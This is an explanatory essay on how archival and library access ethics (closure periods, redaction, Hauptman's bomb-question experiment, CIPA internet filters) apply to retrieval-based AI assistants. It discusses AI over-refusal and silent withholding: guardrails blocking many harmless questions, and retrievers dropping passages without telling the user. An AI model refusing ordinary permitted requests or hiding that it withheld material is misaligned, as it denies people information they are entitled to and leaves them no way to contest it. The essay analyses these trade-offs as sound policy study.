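# What Archives and Libraries Can Teach Retrieval-Based AI About Sensitive Material

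## How retrieval assistants work and how archives and libraries control access

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents for a question, and a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, answers from them as well as or instead of from what it learned in training. Retrieval assistants, which work this way, include AI web search and office assistants that answer from a company's files. Some of the documents they can reach are private, confidential, culturally restricted or dangerous, so somebody has to decide what the assistant may read, whom it may answer and what it may repeat. Archivists and librarians faced such decisions long before AI developers did, and their professional bodies have written rules for making them.

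### One question, step by step

Suppose that a town archive runs an assistant on its website, and a visitor types: "When did the Mill Street bridge open?"

The archive's software does most of its work before the visitor arrives. It extracts the text of each document and splits it into passages of perhaps two hundred words, so 4,000 documents become about 30,000 passages. An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a list of at least several hundred numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The documents are the system's corpus, and the searchable structure the software builds from them, here a store of vectors, is its index. Many systems also keep an ordinary keyword index.

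When the question comes in, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and a program called the retriever compares it with those of the passages. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

similarity(q, p) = (q · p) / (‖q‖ ‖p‖)

Here q is the vector of the question and p that of a passage. The nearer the result is to 1, the closer the two are in meaning, as estimated by the embedding model. The retriever sorts the passages by this score and keeps the top few, say five: the council minute that records the opening, two newspaper reports, an engineer's letter and a later plan for repairs. The software puts these five in the prompt, the text the language model reads, along with the question and an instruction to answer from the passages and cite them. The model writes that the bridge opened on 3 May 1931 and cites the council minute. Many assistants repeat this process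 several times, with the model rewording the search after reading the first results.

Splitting a document can separate a restriction from the material it covers. If a notice on the cover of a file closes the file until 2040, the notice ends up in one passage and the contents in others, and the retriever may return the contents alone. Developers can prevent this by labelling every passage with its source, date and restrictions. The label records part of what archivists call provenance, a record's documented origin and chain of custody. Besides the five passages, the model may draw on information about the bridge from its training, and it can combine facts that appear in separate sources.

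The archive can control access at five points along the way:

1. *What enters the index.* If staff leave a document out, the retriever cannot find it, though the model may still have met it in training.
2. *Who may search which part.* The software can check the visitor's rights and drop any passage from a document that this visitor is not entitled to open. Developers call this permission trimming.
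3. *What the ranking returns.* Sensitivity-aware search ranks documents by relevance while trying to keep sensitive ones out of the results.
4. *What the model says.* A guardrail is training, or a separate filter, for stopping harmful answers. Even a clean corpus may need one, since in some experiments safe documents led to unsafe answers.
5. *What the archive withdraws later.* Takedown means withdrawing material that the archive has already published. Staff have to delete the passages and vectors along with the document, and they cannot call back copies that visitors have saved.

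Controls applied early in the retrieval process are more reliable but less selective. Leaving a patient's letters out of the index prevents the assistant from retrieving them for anyone, including the patient. A guardrail can take the particular question into account, but by then the sensitive passage is already in the model's context, so a failure can expose it.

### Four kinds of sensitive material

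The bridge's opening date is harmless to share, but the same collection may hold sensitive material. A hospital note about a labourer who fell from the scaffolding is a personal record, and releasing it could hurt him or his family. The collection may also hold a losing contractor's bid, which the town received in confidence. A community may restrict photographs of a burial ground by the river under its own rules about who may see them. An engineer's drawing may show which supports would bring down the span if they failed, and someone could use it to harm people who do not appear in the record.

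Archivists' rules do not cover all four equally. The International Council on Archives' *Principles of Access to Archives* (2012), the profession's international baseline, list the usual subjects of general restrictions: personal data and privacy, safety, investigations and law enforcement, commercial secrets, and national security. That list omits a community's own rules, but they do appear in the Society of American Archivists' *SAA Core Values Statement and Code of Ethics*, last revised in August 2025, which warns that access to specialised knowledge "can cause irreparable harm".

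Software can detect some of this material far more easily than the rest. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning at the Intersection… of Privacy and Archives* (Khuhro, Gilmore and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 52 works and found that software could identify personal information with a standard form, such as telephone and social insurance numbers. The tools of the time often could not identify ethnicity or sexual orientation, because so much depended on context. The burial-ground photographs would be even harder to detect, since the rule that makes them sensitive may not be in the file.

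### Published works and unique records

A library mostly holds published works, which their authors and publishers chose to make public and which usually exist in other copies. An archive mostly holds records that people and organisations produced in the course of their affairs, such as letters, minutes and case files. The International Council on Archives' *Universal Declaration on Archives* (2010) describes archives as "a unique and irreplaceable heritage". Many of the people who appear in these records never agreed to publication, and some do not know the records exist.

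Librarians and archivists have different ethics about refusing access because their collections differ. Refusing a reader a book seldom protects anyone named in it, since the book is already published, so librarians treat refusal with suspicion. Archivists have more to weigh, because opening a file may expose someone for the first time, while closing it may withhold the only evidence there is.

Libraries and archives differ most over removing parts of a document. In *B.2 Intellectual Freedom (Old Number 53)*, the policy chapter that contains the Library Bill of Rights, the American Library Association condemns expurgation, the removal of parts of a work, as "censorship." The International Council on Archives recommends much the same practice, redaction, as a way to give readers more. Redaction can increase access because archives often withhold an unredacted file entirely, whereas a library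 would lend the uncut book.

Libraries and archives also treat readers differently. The American Library Association defines privacy as inquiry "without having the subject of one's interest examined or scrutinized by others". This is part of intellectual freedom, the principle that readers may seek any lawful information without justifying themselves. By contrast, the International Council on Archives' *Technical Guidance on Managing Archives with Restrictions* (2014) calls for every user to show identification and for staff to keep a confidential log of who asked for restricted material. Many libraries also hold archives, so both approaches can apply in the same building.

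### Closure, sensitivity review and redaction

An archive can restrict who may see a record, under what conditions, or from what date. A closure period is the fixed time a record stays restricted. Jaillant and Rees write in *Applying AI to digital archives* that archives normally keep records with personal data closed while the person is alive, and that the UK National Archives suggests presuming a lifespan of 100 years unless there is proof otherwise. On that presumption, a file about a child born in 1950 would open in 2050.

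Before records are released, someone has to read them to find out what needs restricting. This is called sensitivity review, or "screening" by the International Council on Archives. Reviewers first use what they know about a file to decide whether it needs screening. Recent investigation files do, for example, but enlistment papers of soldiers who died long ago don't. Reviewers skim the records and read closely only where sensitive details are likely. When they find one, they check whether it is already lawfully public, for instance through open court proceedings, or whether the person has died. If the archive has the resources, a second reviewer examines everything the first proposed to withhold and spot-checks the rest.

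The council prefers that these reviewers not also serve the public, since they might accidentally reveal what they have read. A retrieval assistant combines the two jobs when the same model reads the restricted passages and answers the visitor.

Redaction removes particular words or images so that the archive can release the rest. Archivists work on a copy and mark where they removed something, why, and by what authority. In an electronic document, they fill the gap with marks of the same length to show how much is missing, and they must ensure that nobody can reverse the deletion. If the remainder would be misleading or unintelligible, the whole item stays closed and a withdrawal sheet takes its place in the file. The catalogue needs the same care, because a title can reveal a name that the archivist has removed from the page.

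All of this takes a great deal of human reading, and digital collections are now too large for it. Khuhro and colleagues cite a 2017 account of almost 300 terabytes of White House emails at the US National Archives, where archivists had not systematically opened any of them to the public. They conclude that there are far too many records to review one by one. Paper records were also protected because they were hard to find, which is known as practical obscurity. Digital search removes that protection.

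Many institutions have responded by closing whole collections. *Unlocking digital archives* (Jaillant and Caputo, 2022) describes the papers of the poet Wendy Cope, which the British Library acquired in 2011 with 25,556 emails. A decade later readers could see none of this material, and the public catalogue gave neither a description nor an opening date. Jaillant and Caputo call it unethical to close publicly funded archives for an indeterminate time, and ask whether institutions are protecting the people in the records or their own reputations. Software was of limited help. A program for managing email archives flagged "mushroom" in Cope's shopping list because its word list classed mushrooms as a drug, an example of overblocking, or withholding harmless material. Underblocking, or letting through what the rule was meant to stop, is harder to notice and usually does more damage.

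### Four questions for any restriction

The Principles of Access and the Society of American Archivists' code set out what the profession expects of archivists. The equivalent for librarians is the American Library Association's *Library Bill of Rights*, which dates from 1939 and gained an article on readers' privacy in 2019. None of the three is law. Together they suggest four questions to ask about any restriction, whether an archivist puts it on a box or a developer on an index: who decides, on what grounds, how long does the restriction last, and what appeal is available?

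The International Council on Archives recognises restrictions that come from legislation, from the policy of the archive or its parent body, or from a donor. Archivists take part in these decisions and apply them. The Society of American Archivists also gives communities of origin a say. It says archivists should not copy or circulate material that a community has designated as culturally sensitive without the community's "express permission". This is a recent change. *Proposed Revisions to SAA's Core Values Statement and Code of Ethics* (Riley, Vaden and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the 2020 wording, under which archivists would only encourage researchers to consult the people represented. Individual library workers have little discretion. The American Library Association (2026) expects them to give "accurate, unbiased responses to all requests", whatever their personal beliefs.

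Where no law requires closure, the International Council on Archives wants archivists to restrict access only if they can identify a "specific harm to a legitimate private or public interest" that for the time being outweighs the benefit of disclosure. The Society of American Archivists asks for "a presumption of openness", with particular care for people who had "no voice or role" in making the collection. It also admits that its values sometimes conflict and that none clearly takes precedence. The American Library Association's Library Bill of Rights rules out certain grounds for restriction. "Materials should not be proscribed or removed because of partisan or doctrinal disapproval", and libraries should not refuse readers because of their origin, age, background or views.

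Archives can consider who a reader is, but only as a member of a category. An adoptee may see a file that is closed to others, and victims of serious crimes under international law may see the evidence they need to assert their rights. Everyone within a category gets the same terms, and an item that archivists open to one member of the general public is open to all. A reader's purpose matters less. The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe holds that people should have access to historical documents whatever their reasons, though it accepts that knowing those reasons may help officials apply the limits on classified documents more narrowly.

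The International Council on Archives says restrictions must be "clear and of stated duration". They last for a set period or until an event such as a person's death, and archivists periodically review them and lift those that no longer apply. An end date suits the labourer's hospital note and the contractor's bid but fits the burial-ground photographs poorly, and the Society of American Archivists sets no end date on the need for a community's permission. The engineer's drawing stays dangerous for as long as the bridge stands, so a restriction that ends when the bridge is gone makes more sense than one that lasts a set number of years. The Library Bill of Rights has no closure periods because it is based on the assumption that the library's materials are open.

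"Users have the right to appeal a denial of access", according to the International Council on Archives. The archive gives its reasons in writing, and the archivists who refused access may provide information for the appeal but may not decide it. In public archives, a second appeal may go to an independent authority. The Society of American Archivists' code has no appeal procedure and refers readers to the Council's Principles for more on access. Libraries also need a written procedure, but theirs covers challenges to items in the collection, typically from someone who wants a book removed. A retrieval assistant could need both procedures, one for users who want a withheld passage and one for people who find their own names in an answer.

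People cannot appeal a refusal they do not know about, so the International Council on Archives has archivists disclose that closed material exists, as far as they can without revealing the secret itself. Trudy Huskamp Peterson, who chaired the group that drafted the Principles, lists the replies that researchers say they usually get when they ask for sensitive records: the records never existed, they were destroyed, the archive does not have them, or the researcher cannot see them. Only the last gives the researcher a decision to contest. When a retriever silently drops a passage from its top five, the visitor gets none of these replies and has no way to know that the passage was withheld.

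The American Library Association's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries*, which its council approved in June 2026, addresses part of this problem. Under the guidance, libraries should regularly check AI-assisted ranking for patterns that make particular topics, authors or viewpoints harder to find. Patrons have a right to know why an automated system made a decision that affects them. Libraries should also keep ordinary ways of searching, such as looking up a known title or browsing by subject, so that readers who suspect something is missing from the results can look for it without the AI.

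## Librarians asked how to build a bomb: Hauptman's experiment and the dispute over neutrality

The American Library Association's rule that library workers answer every request is usually easy to follow. In the 1970s Robert Hauptman, then a library school student, tested how librarians would respond to a request that sounded dangerous. His 1976 article in the *Wilson Library Bulletin*, "Professionalism or Culpability? An Experiment in Ethics", helped start a long dispute over how neutral a librarian should be.

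### Thirteen reference desks

Hauptman went to six public and seven academic libraries. According to Rootes (2003), in *Information Ethics, a Philosophical Approach*, he first made sure at each one that he was speaking to the reference librarian, whose job is to help readers find information. He tried to seem to be of questionable character. He asked for material on making a small explosive, including the chemistry of a particular substance, and then asked whether the explosive could blow up a suburban house.

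In *Ethics and the Dissemination of Information* (Hauptman, 1991), a journal issue that Hauptman later edited, the medical librarian M. Sandra Wood writes that the librarians he asked gave him the information. Bunge's *Ethics and the Reference Librarian* reports that Hauptman accused the librarians of following professional ethics unthinkingly and failing to make their own ethical judgement.

Compliance alone cannot prove that charge, because Hauptman could not have distinguished a librarian who thought hard about the request and decided to help from one who never thought about it. Thirteen visits by one man with one question also give little idea of how librarians in general would behave.

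Refusals are no easier to interpret. Bunge cites Samuel Rothstein's description of reference librarians, who serve strangers whose needs they cannot really know and must immediately answer questions on almost any subject, in public and in a hurry. Many cope by cutting interviews short and rushing searches. A reader may therefore leave with nothing because the librarian had a moral objection, didn't know enough about the subject or was hurrying to serve a long queue.

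Later researchers tried other topics. Robert Dowd tested librarians in 1989 with a question about cocaine. *Excuse me, how do I commit suicide?* (Južnič, 2001) describes a study that tested whether librarians in Slovenian public libraries would be reluctant to help with questions about suicide, necrophilia and photographs of corpses. It attributes the problem to the quality of the reference service rather than to ethical difficulties.

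The Slovenian result does not settle Hauptman's question, because the harms are different. A bomb threatens other people, while information about suicide mainly endangers the person asking, and a photograph of a corpse is more likely to distress people than to injure them. A librarian could provide all the material requested in the Slovenian study on principle and still refuse to help a man who seemed to want to destroy a house.

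Wood argues that a bad computer search can amount to censorship, since the reader never learns what it missed, and that withholding an answer when the librarian knows the right source may be censorship too. Retrieval assistants make it harder to tell a bad search from a withheld answer. If the town archive's assistant gives a vague reply about the Mill Street bridge, a guardrail may have blocked a better one, or the retriever may have returned the wrong five passages. The visitor can't tell which unless the assistant says plainly that it is declining to answer.

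### Hauptman's case for responsibility

Neutrality was already a well-known ideal when Hauptman made his visits. In 1962 the British librarian D. J. Foskett gave a lecture called *The Creed of a Librarian: No Politics, No Religion, No Morals*. He meant that librarians who set aside their own convictions at work can enter into those of any reader. Later in the decade, as Rosemary Ruhig Du Mont recounts in Hauptman's 1991 issue, American librarians divided over social responsibility. Some wanted libraries to work for a more equal society, while others defended intellectual freedom from a position of neutrality. Hauptman applied this dispute to an individual reader's request at the reference desk.

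Hauptman believed that a professional role does not suspend ordinary duties. In 1979 he wrote that professionalism brings with it "the willingness to assume responsibility for one's actions". In his view, a librarian who can foresee that an answer will help someone hurt a third person shares responsibility for the harm, and cannot pass it to the reader or to a code of ethics. According to Bunge, Hauptman argued in his 1988 book *Ethical Challenges in Librarianship* that the duty to protect other people from injury should have limited what the thirteen librarians did for him. He also drew on Kant to argue that librarians should ask whether they would act the same way in every similar case, and should treat people as ends and never merely as means.

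The Kantian test supports refusal less clearly than Hauptman might have hoped. A librarian who turns him away has to be willing to turn away everyone who asks the same thing, including a chemistry student and someone who lives near a quarry. Bunge values the test because it keeps a librarian from giving too much weight to the peculiarities of one encounter, and Hauptman's shady manner was one of those peculiarities.

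Bunge accepts that harm to others can limit a librarian's duty to a reader. He sees this as a conflict between the special obligations a librarian has to a reader and the general obligations everyone has to third parties. He thinks Hauptman was wrong to describe it as a conflict between professional and personal ethics. On Hauptman's account, a librarian with a religious objection to birth control could cite it as a reason not to help someone find a book on the subject. Bunge says that such beliefs must give way.

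Current codes are closer to Bunge than to Hauptman. A presentation on library neutrality from the Canadian group Ex Libris (2025) compared the codes of the Canadian Federation of Library Associations and the American Library Association. Only the Canadian code uses the word "neutrality", but under both, library workers must keep personal convictions separate from professional duties and have responsibilities to society. Librarians can appeal to those responsibilities when they think a reader is dangerous, but not when they merely disapprove of the reader's interests.

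### The defence of answering

Defenders of intellectual freedom replied that librarians who withhold information because someone might misuse it reason like censors. Dorothy Broderick wrote in 1982 that she was convinced most people, given access to all points of view, would choose what was least destructive for themselves and for society. "I worry far more about decisions based on ignorance", she added. On the question of intent, John Swan, who debated Hauptman in print, wrote that "reading about bomb building is not the same as bombing".

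Hauptman's own visits support Swan. He had no plan to blow up a house and was only playing a suspicious character, so any librarian who refused him because he seemed suspicious would have misjudged him. Hauptman could answer that people must act on the evidence they have, and that refusing a harmless student does much less damage than helping a bomber.

Bunge tries to say how much evidence a librarian needs to refuse a request. A librarian may refuse when faced with "reasonably clear and certain knowledge" that the reader intends something illegal or injurious. A vague suspicion or the mere possibility of misuse is not enough. The seriousness of the harm also matters. He notes that librarians generally let readers look up names and addresses in published directories, although this can lead to harassment, but would decide differently if they knew that a reader intended violence.

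The thirteen librarians were probably right to help under the first standard, since Hauptman never stated a plan, but the second gave them reason to hesitate, because his question about the house suggested a grave harm. Bunge does not say how to weigh a small probability against a large harm, and much of the dispute is about how to do that.

Defenders of neutrality also argue that some readers would stop coming if librarians reported or questioned them. Bunge gives the example of librarians who report suspected plagiarism to students' teachers. He thinks students who learn of it will avoid the reference desk and perhaps the library, and that this would do more damage than the reports could prevent. Asking people about their motives could also deter someone with an embarrassing illness or an unpopular opinion.

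### The same arguments applied to a retrieval assistant

An assistant is no better than a librarian at verifying intent, and in some ways it is worse. It usually cannot see the person or ask a colleague for a second impression. It may have earlier conversation to draw on, which a librarian meeting a stranger lacks. But a user who is refused can reword the question ten times in a few minutes, whereas Hauptman had to travel to another library.

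Most people who ask an assistant about explosives are presumably harmless too, and simple arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that an assistant receives ten million questions on some dangerous subject in a year and that one asker in 100,000 means harm. That makes 100 dangerous questions. Suppose also that a guardrail stops 90% of these and wrongly stops 1% of the rest. It will block 90 dangerous questions and about 100,000 harmless ones, or roughly 1,100 harmless questions for each dangerous one. On these invented figures, the guardrail does more good than harm only if

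p × H > 1,100 × c

where H is the harm that one malicious user could do, p is the chance that the refusal prevents it, and c is the cost of refusing one harmless reader. For an attack that could kill hundreds of people, the left side can easily be larger even when p is small. For a question about the effects of a common drug it probably isn't, and the refusals may themselves put people in danger. The argument that most askers are harmless is therefore strong against broad refusals and weak against narrow ones that cover only the gravest harms.

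The number of questions doesn't affect this comparison, because an assistant with ten times as many users has ten times as many of both kinds. Scale matters for other reasons. The developer of a popular assistant should expect to see, every year, an event that a single librarian will almost certainly never encounter. Thirteen librarians also decide separately, while a single model with one guardrail tends to repeat a mistake wherever the same question comes up.

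This strengthens Hauptman's argument but applies it to different people. A librarian had moments to decide about a stranger, while a developer can foresee that some users will be malicious, test the system before release and consult specialists about which answers would do real damage. An archive deciding which documents to index can do the same. The American Library Association likewise holds in its AI guidance that "humans remain accountable for AI-automated decisions and their consequences". Bunge adds that if a library restricts its answers to certain kinds of question, it should settle the policy carefully in advance, apply it impartially and tell the public, so that readers know when to look elsewhere.

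Asking users why they want information works badly for an assistant. A malicious user will give whatever reason gets a result, and an honest one may have to disclose an illness or a family crisis to a machine that stores the reply. Asking what users need is different because its only purpose is to improve the search. Reference librarians do this all the time, and an assistant might ask whether a user wants a bridge's construction drawings or a short history of it.

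Questions about suicide need separate treatment because the person at risk is the one asking. Wood thought that a hospital librarian approached by a distraught reader should probably provide the information but also consider contacting the hospital's social services. That advice assumes that the librarian can see the reader's distress and has a colleague nearby. An assistant often has neither advantage, which is a reason for it to be more careful than Wood's librarian and to put the reader in touch with people who can help.

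### Finding a source and writing out the answer

Hauptman made two different requests on his visits. He asked for material on the chemistry of an explosive, which a librarian can find on a shelf. He also asked whether a device would destroy a suburban house, which an engineer would have to answer by applying the chemistry to a particular target.

Reference librarians have long distinguished between these two kinds of help. Bunge says that they are specially trained to find sources and show readers how to use them, but not to interpret the sources or advise readers what to do. This is why they do not give medical or legal advice. Wood cites the same rule for health information, which the librarian should provide "without interpretation, without opinion or counseling". The rule exists mainly to protect readers from amateur advice, but it also limits how much a librarian contributes to a dangerous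 project. Bunge admits that explaining how to use a reference tool is often hard to distinguish from interpreting an entry in it.

A retrieval assistant crosses that line in ordinary use. Suppose a visitor asks the town archive which part of the Mill Street bridge is weakest. A librarian might say which boxes hold the engineer's papers and the repair plans. The visitor would still have to read them, understand the drawings, notice that a letter corrects one of the measurements, and work out which part is weakest. The assistant could do all of this in a few seconds, then answer questions about anything the visitor didn't understand. Even if each document were harmless by itself, the answer could contain something that none of them states.

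It can be argued that the two acts are the same, because the documents are open, the reader has a right to see them, and a skilled reader would reach the same answer. An assistant that quotes one passage in full does little more than open a book at the right page. The argument is weaker when the assistant combines sources, fills gaps from its training and fits the result to the user's circumstances. It then supplies skill as well as access, and lack of skill is one of the things that stops people from carrying out harmful plans. On Hauptman's principle, the more the assistant contributes, the more responsibility it should bear. Swan's distinction between reading and acting still applies, but an assistant that helps someone plan has moved some way towards acting.

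People may also trust the written answer more than they should. Wood reported in 1991 that people would accept a computer's response over the same response from a librarian. Some people who searched a medical database and found nothing concluded that nothing existed, when they had only mistyped a word. A fluent paragraph, even one with citations, prompts less checking than a list of sources does. Someone who acts on a mistaken summary of a medical or engineering document could be hurt even though no one meant harm.

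Limiting assistants to listing sources would remove most of this risk, but also most of their value. Wood points out that members of the public often come to a medical library without knowing their own diagnosis, so even a thorough interview can't produce the right question. An assistant that explains unfamiliar terms and compares sources can help them greatly. A reasonable compromise is for the assistant to answer normally on most subjects, and on a few dangerous ones to point to open sources without assembling their contents. Readers then keep the access that librarians have defended, and do the assembly themselves, as librarians would always have expected. This protects less than it seems to if readers can paste the documents into another assistant, but the archive still doesn't assemble the material for them.

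### What reader confidentiality means for logs

Librarians decline to ask readers for their reasons, and they also keep readers' requests confidential. Bunge says a librarian should reveal confidential information only after very careful thought, and only when silence is highly certain to have serious consequences or a competent legal authority requires disclosure. By that standard, Hauptman's manner and his question about a house were not enough reason for the librarians who helped him to report him to the police.

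Wood mentions that the FBI had asked librarians for information about library use by "suspicious" individuals. She also describes a hospital that let a lawyer with a case against it use its library. The hospital's administrator later asked the librarian for everything the lawyer had requested. Wood says that a librarian should refuse, though the demand came from the librarian's employer.

A retrieval assistant creates a fuller record than a library loan. A loan record shows that someone borrowed a book on divorce, while an assistant's log can include the question in the reader's own words, the follow-up questions, the time, the account and the passages the retriever returned. In the hospital case, such a log would have shown the administrator how the other side was building its argument. Librarians faced an early form of this problem when they ran computer searches for readers. As Wood notes,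 readers had to fill in forms, many libraries kept copies of the results, and other people could come across them by accident.

Bunge reports four precautions that M. Kathleen Cook and Mary K. Isbell proposed for search records in 1986: let few people see them, keep them for a short time, record as little as possible about the reader's identity, and release information only with the reader's approval. All four suit an AI assistant's logs. They can make misuse harder to detect, though, because an operator may need logs to notice someone who splits a dangerous request into twenty innocent-looking questions over a week. Short retention and restricted access still allow some of this checking while preventing the operator from building a permanent file on everyone who has asked about chemistry.

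Archives, however, keep a confidential log of who asks for restricted records. An institution with both restricted and open material could record who opens a restricted file through the assistant, much as it would in the reading room, and keep no lasting record of named readers' questions about open books. The software would use the restriction label on each passage to determine which rule applies.

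The American Library Association has made confidentiality a large part of its policy on AI. It formed a 30-member working group in 2025, and its announcement, *ALA Council adopts Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* (2026), describes the resulting guidance as help for libraries writing or revising their own policies. Under the guidance, a library should find out whether a vendor logs prompts and searches, how long it keeps them, how the library can have them deleted, and whether the vendor trains models on them. Staff should also not enter reading histories or reference conversations into an AI system unless the library has formally approved it for that use.

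The guidance also treats AI as a possible threat to intellectual freedom, for example when a system hides how it ranks information or maximises engagement at the expense of readers' independent judgement. The association advises libraries to ask, before buying an AI tool, how its moderation works and whether they can control it. This matters for the dispute Hauptman began, because a library that buys an assistant also accepts the vendor's decisions about which questions to refuse. If a library cannot find out what happens to its readers' data, the association advises it to delay adopting the system, limit its use, refuse it or stop using it.

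## Internet filters in American public libraries

In 2000, Congress made Internet filters a condition of federal funding, so American libraries had to accept vendors' hidden blocking decisions long before AI assistants existed. The dispute that followed produced careful measurements of what filters wrongly blocked and led to a Supreme Court ruling that depended heavily on whether a reader could ask a librarian to lift a block.

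### Federal money and its condition

By 2000, 95% of U.S. libraries offered the public Internet access, according to the Supreme Court's *United States v. American Library Association* (2003). Some patrons used it to look at pornography and left images on screens and printers, where staff and children came across them. Almost 17% of public libraries filtered at least some of their terminals, and 7% filtered all of them.

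The Children's Internet Protection Act made filtering a condition of two subsidies. One was the E-rate, a discount on Internet service worth $58.5 million to libraries in the year to June 2002. The other was a programme of library technology grants, for which Congress appropriated more than $149 million in fiscal 2002. A library that took either subsidy had to run software that blocked obscene images and child pornography for everyone, and images "harmful to minors" for minors. The condition covered every computer with Internet access, including those the library had paid for itself and those that only staff used. Libraries could keep unfiltered access by declining both subsidies.

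Filters of the time sorted websites into categories such as "Pornography" and "Violence". Each library chose which categories to block, and could exempt categories such as "Medical" and add or remove single sites. A reader who tried to open a blocked site saw a notice that the filter had blocked it. Congress wanted to block explicit pictures, but the programs that filter companies used to find sites could search only text. They missed explicit photographs on pages without words and flagged innocent pages that contained suspect words.

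The Act also let library staff switch the filter off "for bona fide research or other lawful purposes". They could do this for anyone under the grants, but only for adults under the E-rate.

### What a stricter setting cost

In late 2002, while the challenge to the Act was before the Supreme Court, the Kaiser Family Foundation published a study of how filters affected searches for health information. The foundation publishes sexual health information itself and, as Government Technology reported, paid $200,000 for the study partly to learn how much of its own work the filters blocked.

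*Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, 2002) tested seven internet filters, each at two or three levels of strictness. One was for home use, and the other six were common in schools and libraries. beSpacific's *Web Filters Block Health-Care Sites* lists those six as 8e6, CyberPatrol, N2H2, SmartFilter, Symantec and Websense. To imitate teenagers looking things up, the researchers ran 24 searches on health topics and six for pornography. They sorted the 3,987 results into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and 1,004 others. They added a list of 586 leading health sites for teenagers, then tried to open the sites through the filters.

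The average results were:

| Setting | Pornographic sites blocked | Pornographic sites let through (underblocking) | Health sites blocked (overblocking) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 13% | 1.4% |
| Intermediate | 90% | 10% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 9% | 24% |

Applied to the 516 pornographic and 2,467 health sites from the searches, these rates mean that moving from the least to the most restrictive setting blocks about 21 more pornographic sites and about 560 more health sites, or roughly 27 health sites for each pornographic one. The trade-off is by far the worst in the last step, from intermediate to most restrictive, which blocks about five more pornographic sites and some 470 more health sites. The published rates are rounded, so these ratios are rough, but no plausible rounding would make the last step a good trade-off.

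The choice of product mattered much less. At the least restrictive setting, the best filter blocked 0.6% of health sites and the worst blocked 2.3%. Victoria Rideout of the Kaiser foundation, who co-wrote the study, concluded that "a little filtering is probably OK".

Even at the least restrictive setting, however, the filters blocked about 10% of the health sites that came up for some terms, such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". The 1.4% average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a teenager with a question about sex, who may also be the reader least willing to ask an adult. InternetNews' *Study* also describes a survey of 20 school districts and library systems, only one of which used that setting. Because the setting was meant to block only pornography, much of the loss of health information resulted from local decisions to block more.

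### How unblocking decided the case

A group of libraries, readers and website publishers, including the American Library Association, sued to stop the Act, and a three-judge court ruled that it violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In June 2003 the Supreme Court reversed that decision six to three, though no single opinion had the support of a majority of the justices.

Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, thought that libraries could filter as part of their ordinary discretion over what to offer. He added that if wrongful blocking did raise a constitutional problem, the ease of having the filter disabled solved it. The government's lawyer had assured the Court that readers would not have to explain why they wanted a site unblocked.

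Justices Kennedy and Breyer, whose votes were needed for the result, put more weight on that assurance. Kennedy wrote that "there is little to this case" if a librarian would unblock a site or disable the filter for an adult "without significant delay". Breyer compared the request with asking for a book from closed stacks or through interlibrary loan, which also takes time and reveals what the reader wants. Both left room for a later challenge if a particular library made unblocking difficult.

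Justice Souter, joined by Justice Ginsburg, said he would not have dissented if adults could get an unblocked terminal by asking, but he didn't believe the Act guaranteed that. It provided that staff "may" disable the filter, which left the choice to them, and its reference to lawful purposes implied that they could judge a reader's reasons. The lower court had also noted that unblocking might take days, especially at small branches.

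Only Justice Stevens rejected unblocking as a remedy even if it worked as the government said. He argued that readers are unlikely to know what a filter is hiding, so they cannot tell whether to ask for it to be unblocked. He compared filtering to keeping much of a library in unmarked, locked rooms. Readers do learn from the on-screen notice that a particular site is blocked, which partly answers his objection, but the notice gives them little help in judging whether the site would be useful.

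Souter's doubts about the wording proved justified in rural Washington State. The North Central Regional Library District would consider unblocking individual sites but would not turn off the filter for adults. Sarah Bradburn, a student training as a drug and alcohol counsellor, could not research youth tobacco use on its computers and had to travel to a library in Spokane, according to the ACLU of Washington, the civil liberties group behind the lawsuit. The state's supreme court upheld the policy under the state constitution in 2010, by six votes to three, as American Libraries' *Ruling* (2010) reported. A federal court ruled in 2012 that selective unblocking on request was enough. Kennedy and Breyer had described a filter that any adult could have turned off, but adults in that district had to ask for each site to be unblocked.

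Unblocking is a form of appeal, though less formal than the one the International Council on Archives recommends for closed records. It can be much faster and, as the government described it, readers don't have to give a reason. But the library that applied the block also decides the request, and only the reader at the terminal can make it. *Internet Filters Screen Out Health Information* (Woznicki, 2002) reported that organisations with medical websites were usually unaware that filters blocked them. N2H2 said it offered a page where people could check whether a site was blocked, but this helped only those who already suspected a block.

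### Secret lists, embarrassment and the argument from selection

Librarians objected that they could not know what they were withholding. Filter companies treated their lists of blocked sites as trade secrets, so a library could choose the category "Pornography" without seeing which sites it contained. One of these companies, N2H2, joined the lawsuit only to keep certain exhibits and testimony confidential, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Jurisdictional Statement*. After the ruling, the American Library Association called for full disclosure by filter makers. Its director for intellectual freedom, Judith Krug, said in InternetNews' *Litigants Find Silver Lining in Web Filter Decision* that she expected libraries with filters to tell readers how easily staff could turn the filters off.

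They also worried about embarrassment. A teenager who has to ask a librarian to unblock a page about HIV reveals what library confidentiality is meant to protect. Rehnquist replied that the Constitution does not guarantee access to information "without any risk of embarrassment". That may be right as law, but the burden on readers remains, and the Kaiser figures suggest that it fell mainly on people with questions about sex. Rehnquist argued more persuasively that if librarians watched readers' screens instead, they would intrude further and become compliance officers whom many readers would avoid.

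The main defence of filters was that libraries have always chosen what to include. No library buys everything, and most leave pornography out of their print collections without anyone calling it censorship. Rehnquist argued that filtering the web applies the same judgement to a collection too large to review item by item. A library could limit readers to sites that staff had approved, but it would then exclude a huge amount of valuable material that nobody had time to examine, more than it would lose by blocking a few categories.

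Souter thought this confused not buying a book with withholding one. A library has to choose among books because money and shelf space are short, while an Internet connection costs the same whichever page a reader opens. He compared filtering to buying an encyclopedia and cutting out pages. He also searched the history of American libraries after the Second World War and found no general practice of refusing an adult a book the library held.

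Rehnquist's argument about scale is persuasive, but it only justifies the first, automatic decision. Once a reader points out a particular page, a librarian can look at it instead of relying on the filter's category. That is why unblocking was so important in the case.

### Removing books after Little v. Llano County

Souter's distinction between declining to acquire a book and removing one now has little legal force in the three states under the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit. In May 2025 the full court ruled against residents of Llano County, Texas, who had sued after officials removed books from the public library. *Book 'Em* (2025), a post on the legal blog 600 Camp, reports the majority's view that the First Amendment gives readers no right to demand particular books from a government library, and that a library's choices about its collection are the government's own speech.

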